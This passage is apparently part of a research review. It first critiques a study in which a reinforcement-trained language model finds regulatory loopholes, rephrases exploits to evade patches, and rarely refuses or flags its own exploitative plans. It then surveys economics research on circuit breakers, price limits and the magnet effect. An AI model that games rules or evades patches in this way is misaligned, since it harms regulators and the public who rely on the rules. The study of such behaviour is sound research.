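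The model may simply have remembered such tricks. Liu and colleagues collected the historical loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, and a language model learns from similar text before any reinforcement learning starts. Memory could also explain another finding. In an environment about drug patents, the first patches followed the order of real reforms in 2003 and 2013, and later ones resembled proposals that Congress had not enacted. Liu and colleagues took this as an example of the model going beyond existing law, but people had published those proposals too.

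The fictional subset was meant to remove this advantage, and on it plain sampling beat training by 8.5 points. Liu and colleagues explain that recall levels off early in these environments because each is built around a planted loophole. That would explain why training added little, but not why it did worse than sampling. All four methods still found more than half of the loopholes, so the models could find them without recognising a real regulation. But sampling's lead casts doubt on the idea that training a model in a new setting makes it better at finding loopholes there.

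One experiment suggests that training can teach a model something general about finding loopholes. A model trained only on the historical rules did more than 15 points better on both of the other subsets than models trained directly on those subsets. This figure is for the best of several versions saved during training, so it probably overstates the advantage.

Asking the untrained model to list the loopholes it knew would have tested its memory more directly. Liu and colleagues did tell it to "hack this system and find a loophole", but they used the answers only to measure how often it refused. Earlier work suggests that direct questions can elicit more than memorised tricks. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on strategies for reducing US tax, and one produced a strategy that appeared to be new.

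Liu and colleagues repeated the training with four other models, which found between 46.25 and 51.88 per cent of the historical fixes. This shows that the behaviour isn't limited to one model, but it's unclear how much the training contributed without results for the same four models before training.

### Larger penalties and other defences

Larger penalties in the historical environments delayed the model's first successful exploit but had little effect on how many it eventually found. Liu and colleagues multiplied every penalty by a factor between 0 and 20 and left the gains unchanged. At a factor of 20, the penalty for a suspended social media account rose from 100 points to 2,000. Even at that factor, the model recovered most of the historical loopholes.

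Part of the explanation is that a penalty has no effect on a plan that never triggers it, and the airline plan included precautions to avoid triggering one. The reward formula also weakens the test. Apart from the bonus for a new record, a plan's reward depends on its rank in its group, not its score. If a 100-point penalty already puts a plan last, a 2,000-point penalty results in the same reward, whereas a fine 20 times as large could bankrupt a firm. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how a learner would respond if the full size of the penalty affected its reward.

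The researchers also tried to restrain the model through the training method, in three environments where the average recall was 0.70 without any defence.

| Change to training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Much less randomness in the model's writing | 0.57 |
| Penalty for drifting away from the original model | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Reward for keeping its choices varied | 0.63 to 0.73 |
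| Resetting the trained part of the model every three steps | 0.67 |

Reducing randomness worked best, probably because the model tried fewer different plans. None of the changes altered what the model gained from a loophole. The differences are small compared with the variation between settings. In the environment about insiders' share sales, recall was 0.30 at one level of randomness, 0.60 at a slightly higher one and 0.30 again at the next.

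Two other safeguards, refusal and self-review, depend on the model recognising that a plan is exploitative. The untrained model often refused when the researchers asked it outright for a loophole, but models almost never refused when the task was to earn points. When the researchers asked the model to review the loopholes found in training, it flagged only 37 per cent of them. It was better at spotting plans with explicit legal or ethical warning signs than plans that relied on vague procedures or the interaction of several rules.

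### A hundred rounds of patches

The patches test the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument more directly than the penalties do, because each patch forbids a particular exploit and leaves the scoring unchanged. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five historical environments.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Round with the best score | Valid plans in the last round | Historical fixes matched |
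|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

The number of loopholes grew throughout. Later plans often used the same underlying exploit as earlier ones but borrowed the language of the patches, so they sounded more compliant. Liu and colleagues found this especially in the drug-patent and credit-card environments. They attribute it to the patches, many of which addressed an exploit's visible form but left its mechanism intact. This result is what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

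The patches also had an effect in these runs. In four of the five environments, scores peaked early and then declined, so the later exploits earned less. In the last round, only one plan across all five environments was valid, and it was one of the six for airline tickets. The others violated a patch or were malformed. A regulator might count that as a success, although real rules can't keep growing without also blocking useful activity. The experiment did not measure how many harmless plans the patches ruled out.

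Longer training did not reliably increase the number of known loopholes found either. The airline run matched seven of the ten historical fixes in 100 rounds, while the judge had credited a single plan from another run with nine. Some of the differences between methods may therefore be due to chance or to the judge.

### A language model as society and as judge

Gemini-3-flash simulated the consequences of each plan, wrote the patches and judged which strategies matched the historical fixes, so its errors could affect the training, the rules and the final results. Liu and colleagues used human annotators to check its work in two of these roles.

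To check the language model's matching, two people independently examined 100 pairs of a strategy and a historical fix, and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 83 pairs, and the model agreed with the final human verdict on 93. In three of its seven errors, the model counted a plan as an exploit when the plan merely did what the fix required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes. In the other four, it missed a real match. The model therefore seems about as reliable as a careful person, at least on the historical rules, from which all the pairs came.

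For the simulation, annotators reviewed 64 plans and the actions that Gemini-3-flash had identified in them. They accepted 89.8 per cent of these interpretations, counting each annotator's verdict separately. Both annotators accepted the interpretation in 34 of the 46 cases where the simulator had recorded at least one action. This check did not cover whether the simulator's consequences were realistic.

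A trained model might also learn to write plans that score well in the simulator without exploiting the regulation. To test for this, Liu and colleagues showed the model 441 pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and mostly chose the plan shown first. They concluded that the model was not simply exploiting the simulator's preferences. But training can reinforce a habit that a model can't describe or use to make predictions. A model that could tell which plans best exploited the regulation should also have done well on this test, so the result doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

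The measure of new loopholes needs similar caution. Liu and colleagues report that 32.6 per cent of the trained model's distinct strategies in the fictional subset matched nothing in the answer key, a higher share than for repeated prompting or evolutionary search. They treat this as a sign of novelty, but a strategy can also fail to match because it wouldn't work. The automated judge gave the trained model's fictional strategies an average feasibility score of only 1.855 on a scale from 1 to 4. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that apparently new strategies have to be checked for feasibility before anyone relies on them.

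### From the simulation to real institutions

Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, generalised from SocioHack and predicted an "institutional DDoS", in which automated systems find and exploit weaknesses in many policy processes at once. The name comes from attacks that flood a website with requests.

Liu and colleagues also warn that similar behaviour may emerge in real deployments, but they interpret their results as evidence that training can produce this behaviour, not as an estimate of economic damage. They tested several open-weight models, but no closed frontier models and no agents that could use tools to carry out a plan. They also didn't test defences that institutions could use, such as expert review of a rule, formal checks of its logic or monitoring after it takes effect, so the failure of the defences they did test doesn't show that every defence would fail.

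The same method could help drafters find loopholes in a regulation before it becomes law. Liu and colleagues suggest running it on the draft and having experts check each supposed loophole. For that use, it matters much less whether a model discovered a loophole or remembered it from a similar rule, because the drafters would want to close it either way.

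## Models and laboratory tests of trading before a halt

Traders' own orders help determine when a circuit breaker halts trading, whereas a company can usually use a gap in a regulation whatever other companies do. If enough traders sell to get out before a halt, the price falls and the halt comes sooner. Economists have modelled this magnet effect since the 1990s, and some have tried to reproduce it in laboratory experiments with students.

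### How expecting a halt can cause one

This time, the trader with 12,000 shares to sell faces no cap on order size, but a circuit breaker, if triggered, would close the market for the rest of the day. The trader plans to sell 6,000 shares now and 6,000 in an hour. Suppose each sale lowers the price by 10 cents per thousand shares sold, and the price recovers within the hour. Two sales of 6,000 then cost 60 cents a share, or $7,200 in total. One sale of 12,000 costs $1.20 a share, or $14,400, so the trader does better by waiting to sell the second half.

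But if the market closes before the second sale, the trader has to keep 6,000 unwanted shares overnight, at a cost of, say, $3 each. If p is the chance of a closure, the expected cost of waiting, in dollars, is

7,200(1 − p) + 21,600p

The $21,600 consists of $3,600 for the first sale and $18,000 for the shares left over. Selling everything at once is cheaper when p is above 0.5.

Other traders will have different cut-offs, depending on how badly they need to sell. Suppose bad news raises the chance of a closure to 30 per cent. Traders with cut-offs below 30 per cent sell at once, which pushes the price towards the trigger and raises the chance to 45 per cent. Traders with cut-offs of up to 45 per cent then sell too, which may raise the chance above 50 per cent. The market can then close on news that would not have closed it without these early sales, even though nobody wanted a closure.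 Bargain hunters might stop the slide, but if the market closed, they too would have to hold their purchases until it reopened.

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, set out the standard form of the theory. In the model, traders who would do better to spread their orders over time bring them forward before a halt, which makes prices more variable. Subrahmanyam also modelled a halt that stops trading in both a large market and a smaller "satellite" market. Traders move from the large market to the small one, and prices become steadier in the large market and more variable in the small one. Subrahmanyam's later review for the British government, *Stock market circuit breakers*, explains that investors have a reason to move if only one market's price can trigger the halt.

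Subrahmanyam (1997), in *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies*, considered traders who know something that others don't. They would like to place one large order before the news gets out, but a large order might itself trigger a halt. They therefore trade less, stopping short of the limit with a margin rather than hurrying. Dealers lose money to informed traders, so when those traders place smaller orders, dealers protect themselves by charging more on small orders generally, which harms small investors. Making the halt partly random reduced the problem because informed traders could predict it less well.

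*On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade* (Subrahmanyam, 1995) compares fixed rules with halts that exchange officials call at their own discretion. Discretion can work better because officials can consider more than the price.

### Why volatility rises near the trigger

In a 1994 model, Subrahmanyam assumed that some traders need to trade. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, instead derived the rush to trade before a halt from investors' ordinary reasons for holding shares. An earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) describes the mechanism in detail.

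Two investors trade a single stock, which stands for the whole market and pays one dividend at the end of the day. News about the dividend arrives continuously. One investor judges the dividend's expected growth correctly, while the other becomes too optimistic after good news and too pessimistic after bad news. Whichever investor is more optimistic at the time borrows from the other to buy more stock. If the price falls by a set percentage from its opening level, the stock market closes until the dividend arrives.

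Suppose the optimist has $100 and borrows $50 to hold $150 of stock. While the market is open, this debt is safe because the optimist can sell some stock whenever the price falls. Once the market closes, the optimist can't sell, and if the stock loses two-thirds of its value, the optimist has nothing left after repaying the debt. Chen and colleagues assume that investors value wealth by its logarithm, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Such an investor won't accept any chance of losing everything, so the optimist must repay the whole debt by the close.

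The optimist has to sell stock to do so, and only the pessimist can buy it, so the price must fall until the pessimist is willing to buy. Suppose the stock would trade at $100 if the optimist owned everything and at $90 if the pessimist did. In an open market, the price depends on how much wealth each has. If the pessimist has 20 per cent of the wealth, the price is about $98. At the moment of closure, the price is $90, however little wealth the pessimist has.

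The price starts to make this adjustment before the closure, because investors expect it. As a rough illustration, take the price to be an average of $98 if the market stays open and $90 if it closes, weighted by the chance of each. At a 20 per cent chance of closure, the price is $96.40. Now suppose bad news lowers both values by $1 and raises the chance of closure to 40 per cent. The price falls by $2.60, to $93.80. Without a circuit breaker, it would have fallen by $1. Near the trigger, every piece of news changes both the outlook for the dividend and the chance of closure, so the price moves more than it would without a circuit breaker.

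Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect by comparing a market's chance of reaching the trigger within a given time, with and without the breaker. Far from the trigger, the two chances are almost equal. The difference generally grows as the price falls, then disappears at the trigger, where both chances approach 100 per cent. A regulator who studies price records from before the breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often it will fire, and may set it too tight.

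Surprisingly, volatility increases more when the pessimist has less wealth, so a closure disturbs a market most when nearly everyone in it is confident. In the example, closure lowers the price by about $8 if the pessimist has 20 per cent of the wealth, but by only about $2 if the pessimist has 80 per cent.

The result in this model depends on investors who disagree, borrow, and will not risk ruin while the market is closed. None of them tries to trigger the halt or sell before other traders do. The result also depends on a long closure. The effects are stronger early in the day, when more of the session remains, but the first US threshold, a fall of 7 per cent, stops trading for only 15 minutes. Chen, Petukhov and Wang report that their results hold when they relax some other assumptions, including continuous trading and the absence of default.

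### When halts help

In the 2017 version, a halt can only reduce welfare, because trading lets investors share risk and the market has no defect for a halt to correct. In the published version, a halt can also raise welfare when investors trade mainly on mistaken beliefs, because it can protect them from the consequences. It still prevents useful trades when investors trade mainly to share risk.

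Greenwald and Stein had made a different case for halts in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991). When the volume of orders suddenly rises, buyers can't tell what price they will pay, so those who think the stock is cheap stay away. A well-designed halt gives them time to see how many people want to sell and then place their own orders. This benefit doesn't arise in Chen and colleagues' model, where investors always know the price.

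Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, asked when a halt can stop a run. Their model has two periods, and in either one a shock may force all investors to sell. Each sale lowers the price, and investors don't know their place in the queue. Some who don't yet need to sell do so in the first period because they fear having to sell at the same time as everyone else if a shock comes in the second. If no second shock comes, they have sold the asset unnecessarily.

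An exchange would block these precautionary sales if it could reliably tell them apart from sales by investors who need the money now. It can't, so the best threshold depends on which kind is more likely.

- If a shock now is likely, the threshold should be loose, so that investors who need to sell can do so.
- If a later shock is moderately likely, many sales are precautionary and the threshold should be tight.
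- If a later shock is unlikely but possible, a threshold that is too tight can encourage a run.

The last result arises because a halt protects sellers. Suppose that in a run with no halt, the first seller gets $98 and the last gets $80. The risk of being last discourages people from selling without good reason. If the exchange halts trading at $95, nobody sells below that price, so joining the run costs little. Bongaerts and colleagues consider this result consistent with the failure of China's circuit breaker, which the authorities suspended in January 2016 after four days of trading.

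### Halts triggered by volatility

If a fixed price attracts traders' attention, an exchange could use a different trigger. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market in which investors' estimates of the chance of a halt affect the price. When the breaker was set to trigger at a fixed price, its existence alone drew the market price towards that level. This effect was weaker when the halt depended on the level of volatility.

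If a 7 per cent fall triggers a halt, everyone knows that a market down 6.5 per cent is close to one, even if the fall took all day. A slow fall of that size needn't set off a volatility trigger, so traders have no particular price by which they must sell. The effect may not disappear, though, because a rush to sell also raises volatility, and traders who could see it approaching the trigger would still have a reason to leave early. Lera and colleagues present their proposal as a first step towards a better design.

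Hui Chen, the first author of the equilibrium model, also doubts that price alone is a good trigger. Interviewed for Vereckey's MIT Sloan School of Management article *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen suggested that regulators look for more direct evidence that a market has stopped working properly. If they use a price threshold, it should be wider in markets where prices normally move more. Otherwise modest news will often bring the market close to the trigger, where the breaker makes prices less stable.

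### Seventy-two students and three kinds of market

In a laboratory, researchers can control what each trader knows, which records from a real exchange don't show. They can also give traders the same news in markets with and without a halt.

In *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999) divided 72 students, nearly all master's students at Georgia Tech, into nine markets of eight. The students traded certificates by calling out offers. Each certificate paid a dividend after each of three trading periods, which lasted up to three minutes, and the students repeated this three-period cycle six times. Nobody had private information in the first period. Two students learned more about the remaining dividends at the start of the second period, and everyone did at the start of the third.

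In three of the markets, a large price move could close trading for the rest of the period. In three others, it could stop trading for 30 seconds. The last three markets had no interruptions. After each trade, an experimenter checked how far the price had moved from a reference level. A move of 5 to 10 per cent gave a 50 per cent chance of a halt, and a larger one gave a 90 per cent chance.

Ackert and colleagues concluded that the threat of closure made students trade faster. They calculated the rate of trading in each period and averaged these rates, which gave 2.6 trades a minute in markets that could close and just under 1.9 in the other two kinds. But this method exaggerates the difference, because a market could close only immediately after a trade, and a period cut short counted as much as a full three-minute one. A market that closed after one trade in ten seconds, for example, counted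 as having six trades a minute. Dividing total trades by total trading time avoids this distortion.

| Trades per minute of open market | Possible closure | Possible 30-second halt | No interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period (no private information) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Second period (two informed traders) | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Third period (everyone informed) | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| All periods | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

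By this measure, the overall difference almost disappears. Students still traded faster under the threat of closure in the second period, when some knew more than others. When Ackert and colleagues analysed the three periods separately, they also found a significant difference only in the second. However, the result for markets that could close comes from just 50 trades.

The students' accounts support the idea that some of them hurried. After the experiment, several from the markets that could close said they had tried to trade sooner. One with private information said they had "tried to get that first trade in ASAP". Nobody who faced the 30-second halt reported trading earlier, and a few said the pause had given them time to think. This fits the theory, because a trader loses much less by being unable to trade for 30 seconds than for the rest of the period.

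Neither kind of halt had a significant effect on students' profits or on how far prices were from the certificates' expected value. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that traders hurry, but not that this distorts prices. Its tests compared whole periods, so they don't show whether trading accelerated as the price approached the trigger.

Private information seems to have mattered. *Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents* (Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, 2002) describes a second experiment, with another 72 students. The researchers told them that in each period there was a 50 per cent chance that two of the eight traders knew the dividend. In periods when nobody knew it, the possibility of a halt had no effect on the volume of trading. Temporary halts did make prices less accurate in the later periods. Ackert and colleagues suggested that the pause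 gave students time to convince themselves that others knew something.

Ackert later reviewed both experiments in *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, written for the Government Office for Science. Students in the second experiment couldn't submit offers during a halt, Ackert pointed out, so the pause could not provide the main benefit that Greenwald and Stein had described.

### A run with good or bad information

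In *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, Magnani and Munro (2018) designed a market that gave students a strong reason to sell before one another. The students, 80 undergraduates in California, played a series of short rounds in groups of four. Each student began a round with one share and decided only when, if ever, to sell it. The first to sell received 8 points, the second 6, the third 4 and the last 2.

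Each round ended at a random time, after about half a minute on average. In half the rounds, every unsold share then paid 20 points. In the other half, the computer forced any students who still held shares to sell at whatever prices were left. Every four seconds, all four students saw the same signal about which ending was coming.

Selling early never helps the group as a whole. In a forced sale, the four students receive 20 points between them whenever they sell. In a payout, each share sold early has lost at least 12 points. But a student can still gain by going first. If π is the chance of a forced sale and everyone waits, each share is worth on average

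20(1 − π) + 5π

since the four sale prices average 5. This falls to 8, the price for the first seller, when π reaches 0.8. A student who expects to be last should replace the 5 with a 2, and will then want to sell once π passes two-thirds. Magnani and Munro therefore predicted that the first sale would come when π was between 0.67 and 0.8.

In some sessions, the market had a circuit breaker. If a second student tried to sell within three seconds of a sale, the market froze for ten seconds and the second sale did not go through. The freeze was long enough for two more signals. Magnani and Munro also varied how often the signals were correct: 67.5 per cent of the time in some sessions and 53 per cent in others. Both signals during a freeze would be correct about 46 per cent of the time with the more accurate signals and 28 per cent with the less accurate ones.

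| Effect of the circuit breaker | Good information | Poor information |
|---|---|---|
| Time of first sale | 0.6 seconds earlier (not significant) | about 3 seconds earlier |
| Share of possible earnings achieved | up 6.7 percentage points | down 5.6 percentage points |
| The same, second half of the rounds | up 6.9 percentage points | down 2.4 percentage points (not significant) |

The breaker helped when information was good. Students had been selling too soon, and the freeze made them wait for useful signals. But when information was poor, the extra signals were of little use, and the breaker led students to sell earlier.

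The evidence for the benefit is stronger than the evidence for the harm. In the second half of the rounds, when students had more experience, the benefit was just as large, but the loss shrank and was no longer significant. The breaker made no significant difference to the value of π at which the first student sold. This is compatible with the first sale coming three seconds earlier when information was poor, because even two bad signals in a row then raise π only from 50 to 56 per cent. The statistical tests treat hundreds of rounds as separate observations, although the same 80 students played them, so the results may be less certain than they appear.

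In both kinds of session, the first sale came earlier than predicted, at an average π of 58 per cent with good information and 52 per cent with poor information. Magnani and Munro thought risk aversion might explain this, because their prediction assumed that students cared only about average earnings.

A freeze could also concentrate sales. In one round, a freeze blocked a second sale, and the signals that arrived while it lasted raised π above 95 per cent. Two students sold as soon as the market reopened. They lost nothing by selling, because the round ended in a forced sale, but a real market might have had trouble absorbing sales so close together.

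### Students and professional traders

The students in the first experiment by Ackert and colleagues earned an average of about $30 for two hours, and those in Magnani and Munro's earned about $17 for one hour. On a scale from 1 (nominal) to 7 (considerable), the students in the first experiment rated the money 4.4 on average. A fund manager who might be unable to repay a loan during a halt has far more to lose. Higher stakes could make such a manager hurry more than the students did, although experience and professional advice might have the opposite effect.

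The markets were also very small. With four or eight traders, one person's order can set off a halt, while on a large exchange a run requires many people to act at once. Neither group of researchers tested the mechanism in the model of Chen and colleagues, in which investors sell because they can't safely keep their debts through a closure. The students also had no second market to trade in, and in the government review Subrahmanyam noted that nobody had yet tested in a laboratory whether an approaching halt moves trading to other markets. All the traders were people, and Magnani and Munro did not address how trading algorithms would respond.

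## Trading records near price limits

Some investors on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange have learned to profit from its price limit. An ordinary share can rise or fall by at most 10 per cent a day from its previous closing price.

*Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) uses the exchange's account records for 2012 to 2015, which show who was buying and selling. It sorts individuals into five groups by the value of their shares in the previous year and puts institutions, such as mutual funds, in a sixth. The "large investors" are individuals with more than 10 million yuan of shares, about $1.6 million at the time.

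On days when a stock closed at its upper limit, large investors bought, on balance, 0.69 per cent of its tradable shares. The next day they sold 0.51 per cent, about three-quarters of what they had bought. Chinese rules don't let investors sell shares on the day they buy them, so this was the earliest they could sell. Of the large investors, 83.6 per cent bought on the first day and sold on the second, compared with 52.3 per cent of institutions and fewer than 20 per cent of individuals in the next-largest group.

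Investors with less than 5 million yuan, as a group, sold to the large investors on the day of the limit and bought from them the next day at a higher price.

### Why the limit made this profitable

Suppose a stock closed yesterday at 100 yuan, and today's good news is worth 8 yuan, so the price would normally settle at 108. If large investors keep buying until the price reaches its upper limit of 110, onlookers can't tell whether the news was worth 8 yuan or 20. Many stocks that reach their upper limit are worth more than the limit price, and buyers who assume this is one of them will pay more than 110 the next morning. The trick doesn't work at 109, because the price could still have risen if buyers had thought the stock was worth more.

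Chen, Gao and colleagues suggest two other ways the limit helps. Financial news covers stocks that hit it, which attracts new buyers. Speculators can also see from a large rise during the day which stock to push, so they don't need to plan together. Because the limit is public, they can all aim for the same price. Chinese traders call people who do this the "dare-to-die corps for up-limit hits", according to *Statistical Properties and Pre-Hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2015).

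The table shows how stock prices on the Shenzhen and Shanghai exchanges changed after closing at the upper limit and after closing just below it. Chen, Gao and colleagues measured each change relative to stocks of similar size and valuation.

| Period | After closing at the upper limit | After a rise of 9 to 10% that ended below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight | +2.44% | −0.51% |
| During the next day | −0.30% | +0.10% |
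| Days 2 to 5 | +0.40% | −0.57% |
| Days 6 to 20 | −1.46% | −1.26% |
| Days 21 to 120 | −2.28% | −1.47% |
| Total | −1.20% | −3.71% |

Stocks that reached the limit had overnight returns almost 3 percentage points higher than stocks that stopped just short of it. This jump at the threshold, called a notch, rewards traders for getting a stock there. Part of the difference reflects better news about the stocks that reached the limit, but a speculator who pushes a stock to the limit can still benefit from the difference.

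The later fall is weaker evidence because prices also fell after rises that ended below the limit. A long decline seems to follow large rises in general. Rises that reached the limit differed in that prices made an extra gain in the first two days, which then disappeared.

Chen, Gao and colleagues therefore tested whether heavier buying by large investors on the limit day predicted a bigger fall, and it did. They calculate that purchases of average size went with an extra fall of 2.27 per cent over 120 days, relative to what the same purchases predict on an ordinary day, when the stocks that large investors buy tend to do well. The published coefficients imply a shortfall of about 1.3 per cent relative to a limit day on which large investors made no net purchases.

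The limit also produced heavy bunching. On the two exchanges, 6,823 daily rises ended between 9 and 10 per cent, while 54,811 ended at the limit. Between 5 and 10 per cent, each one-point band contained about two-thirds as many rises as the band below it. If that pattern had continued without a limit, about 14,000 rises would have reached 10 per cent or more. The excess doesn't measure how often speculators pushed prices, because news that justifies a 30 per cent rise can keep a stock at its limit for several days in a row, and very large moves are probably more common than this pattern suggests.

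At the lower limit, large investors sold on both days. To profit from pushing a price down, they would have had to sell borrowed shares and buy them back for less, but short selling was difficult and costly in China.

The upper-limit strategy fits the definition of gaming because the investors follow the rule but use a measure intended to calm prices to push them up. The limit stops the price from rising further, and the investors profit from the information this hides.

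### When the limit fell to 5 per cent

Large investors might buy after any big rise and sell to slower buyers the next day. To distinguish this from a response to the limit, Chen, Gao and colleagues studied 119 companies that received "special treatment" status. This status usually follows two years of losses, and it halves the daily limit on a company's shares to 5 per cent. Investors can predict the change two or three months ahead from the company's quarterly results, so they learn little about the company when the limit tightens.

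Before the change, when one of these stocks rose by more than 5 per cent, large investors bought 0.11 per cent of its tradable shares and bought slightly more the next day. After the change, when a stock hit its 5 per cent limit, they bought 0.15 per cent and sold 0.05 per cent the next day. The amounts are small, but the switch from buying to selling is the best evidence in the study that large investors were responding to the limit itself.

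The price evidence is harder to interpret. The overnight gain was 1.6 percentage points larger after a stock hit the new limit than after a rise of more than 5 per cent under the old one. The new limit itself caused some of this difference, because a stock whose news justified an 8 per cent rise now needed two days to rise that far. The fall between days 11 and 120 was also 17.4 points larger, more than three times the original 5 per cent rise. Speculators pushing up prices can't explain all of that, so something else about these troubled companies probably differed between the two periods.

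Daily rises of more than 4 per cent also became more common after the limit tightened. By contrast, *Reconsidering Price Limit Effectiveness* (Kim, Liu and Yang, 2013) used earlier Chinese data and found that a tighter limit for poorly performing stocks could moderate volatility.

### Do prices accelerate towards a limit?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, argue that large investors' buying also explains why prices rise faster as they near an upper limit, but they analysed daily totals and didn't measure how prices moved in the minutes before reaching the limit. Researchers who did measure this generally didn't know who was trading.

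Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, examined 345 Taiwanese stocks at five-minute intervals from January 1998 to March 1999. They found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. The result held after they allowed for momentum, the tendency of a rising price to keep rising. Simulated trading strategies also suggested the effect was large enough to matter economically.

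In *The magnet effect of price limits*, Hsieh, Kim and Yang (2009) studied 439 Taiwanese stocks in 2000 using a logit model, which estimates the probability of an event from several factors at once. The closer a price was to the upper limit, the more likely its next change was to be a rise, and falls became more likely near the lower limit.

*An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect*, by Du, Liu and Rhee, found that in South Korea, returns, trading volume, volatility and order flow accelerated as prices neared the limit. Investors also used more market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. All these changes were faster when the limit was narrower. This comparison helps separate the limit's effect from that of momentum, which shouldn't depend on where the exchange sets the limit.

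The evidence from Shanghai is mixed. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, list a study by Wong, Liu and Zeng that found a magnet effect in trading data from 2002. They also describe a later study by Wan and others that used data from 2000 to 2011 and found a moderate repellent effect, meaning prices tended to stop short of the limit.

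Malaysia's daily price limit is unusually wide, at 30 per cent. Mohamad and Sifat (2018), in *Trading aggression when price limit hits are imminent*, used records from 2015 to 2017, timestamped to the millisecond, to measure how fast prices moved and how aggressively traders placed orders. Most stocks showed a moderate magnet effect, which was stronger at the lower limit, but several showed a repellent effect at the upper limit. A stock that has moved almost 30 per cent in a day is in an extreme situation, so its trading may be a poor guide to trading in markets with narrower limits.

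### How selection can imitate a magnet

Researchers who study only the days on which a price hit its limit may see acceleration toward the limit even when the limit had no effect. Suppose a price moves up or down by one tick each minute on the toss of a fair coin. If researchers line up the days on which it reached the upper limit by the minute it first got there, the last two moves will be upward every day. The last move must be upward to reach the limit, and a downward move just before it would mean the price had already been there.

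On a long enough day, the two moves before those average half a tick upward, and the two before those average three-eighths of a tick. The average price therefore rises faster as it nears the limit, even though the limit does not affect the coin.

This problem affects the evidence from March 2020, when the pandemic set off market-wide halts around the world. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine of these halts in six countries. They fitted a curve to trading before each one and found that returns accelerated substantially. But every case in their sample ended in a halt, so we would expect some acceleration even without a magnet effect. In most cases, trading volume fell as the halt approached, whereas a rush to trade would have raised it.

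Du, Liu and Rhee also fitted curves to the time before a price hit its limit, according to Sifat and Mohamad. Selection could explain some of the acceleration in Korean prices, but it doesn't as easily explain why investors switched to market orders.

Momentum is a separate problem, because traders may still be reacting to the news that moved the price. Sifat and Mohamad found that most studies had no comparison to show what the price would have done without a limit. For comparison, some researchers use "pseudo-events", in which a price makes a similar move when no limit applies.

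### China's four days of market-wide halts

China's short experiment with market-wide circuit breakers provided such a comparison. From 1 January 2016, a move of 5 per cent in the CSI 300 share index halted the whole market for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent closed it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5 per cent trigger at 1.12 p.m. Trading resumed after the halt, and the market closed for the day at 1.33. On 7 January, trading halted at 9.42 a.m. and the market closed at 9.58, about a minute after reopening. The authorities suspended the system the next day.

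In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues analysed futures on the CSI 300 and two other share indices, minute by minute. They excluded everything after the first halt on each day, which left 624 minutes.

As the index approached the trigger, sudden jumps (moves too large for recent volatility to explain) became more common. Each percentage point closer to the trigger raised the chance of a jump in the next minute by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6 per cent. Trading volume also rose, while the number of shares on offer at the best prices stayed about the same. Neither ordinary volatility nor the chance of a further fall increased significantly. Even within one percentage point of the trigger, the CSI 300 futures were about as likely to rise in the next minute as to fall.

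For comparison, Jian and colleagues used five trading days in June 2015, when the index twice fell by more than 5 per cent but China had no circuit breakers. Distance from the imaginary trigger had no significant effect on jumps in that period. They concluded that the effect in January was more likely due to the circuit breakers.

That conclusion rests on very little data, since the CSI 300 futures jumped only ten times in the 624 minutes. The June estimate for these futures had the same sign as the January one and was a little under half as large. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance could easily account for the difference. For one of the other two futures, the estimated effect was larger in June, when there was nothing to attract the price.

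Other researchers reached different conclusions about the same four days. Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, found a magnet effect in the returns of both the index and individual stocks. For a small group of stocks that rose to their own upper limits while the market collapsed, the pull of those limits was, by one measure, six times as strong once the index was within 3 per cent of the market-wide trigger. Sifat and Mohamad list a study by Hao that compared changes across groups and found no magnet effect. The triggers fired on only two days, so the results depend heavily on the choice of method.

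### Slowdowns and null results

Wan and colleagues studied the largest set of price-limit hits, covering all ordinary shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2000 to 2011. Prices hit the upper limit 62,346 times and the lower limit 44,216 times. Leaving out hits at the opening, they timed how long prices took to cover each half-percentage-point step between a 5 and a 10 per cent change. Prices generally slowed as they approached either limit, except in rising markets, where prices moving towards the upper limit kept a fairly steady speed until they were up by about 9 per cent.

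This method avoids the selection problem if it measures the time from the price's first arrival at one level to its first arrival at the next. If coin tosses moved the price, those times would have the same average at every step, even on days chosen because the price hit the limit. The slowdown could still be due to the time of day, because stock markets are usually busiest just after they open, so a price that climbs all morning covers its later steps in a quieter market.

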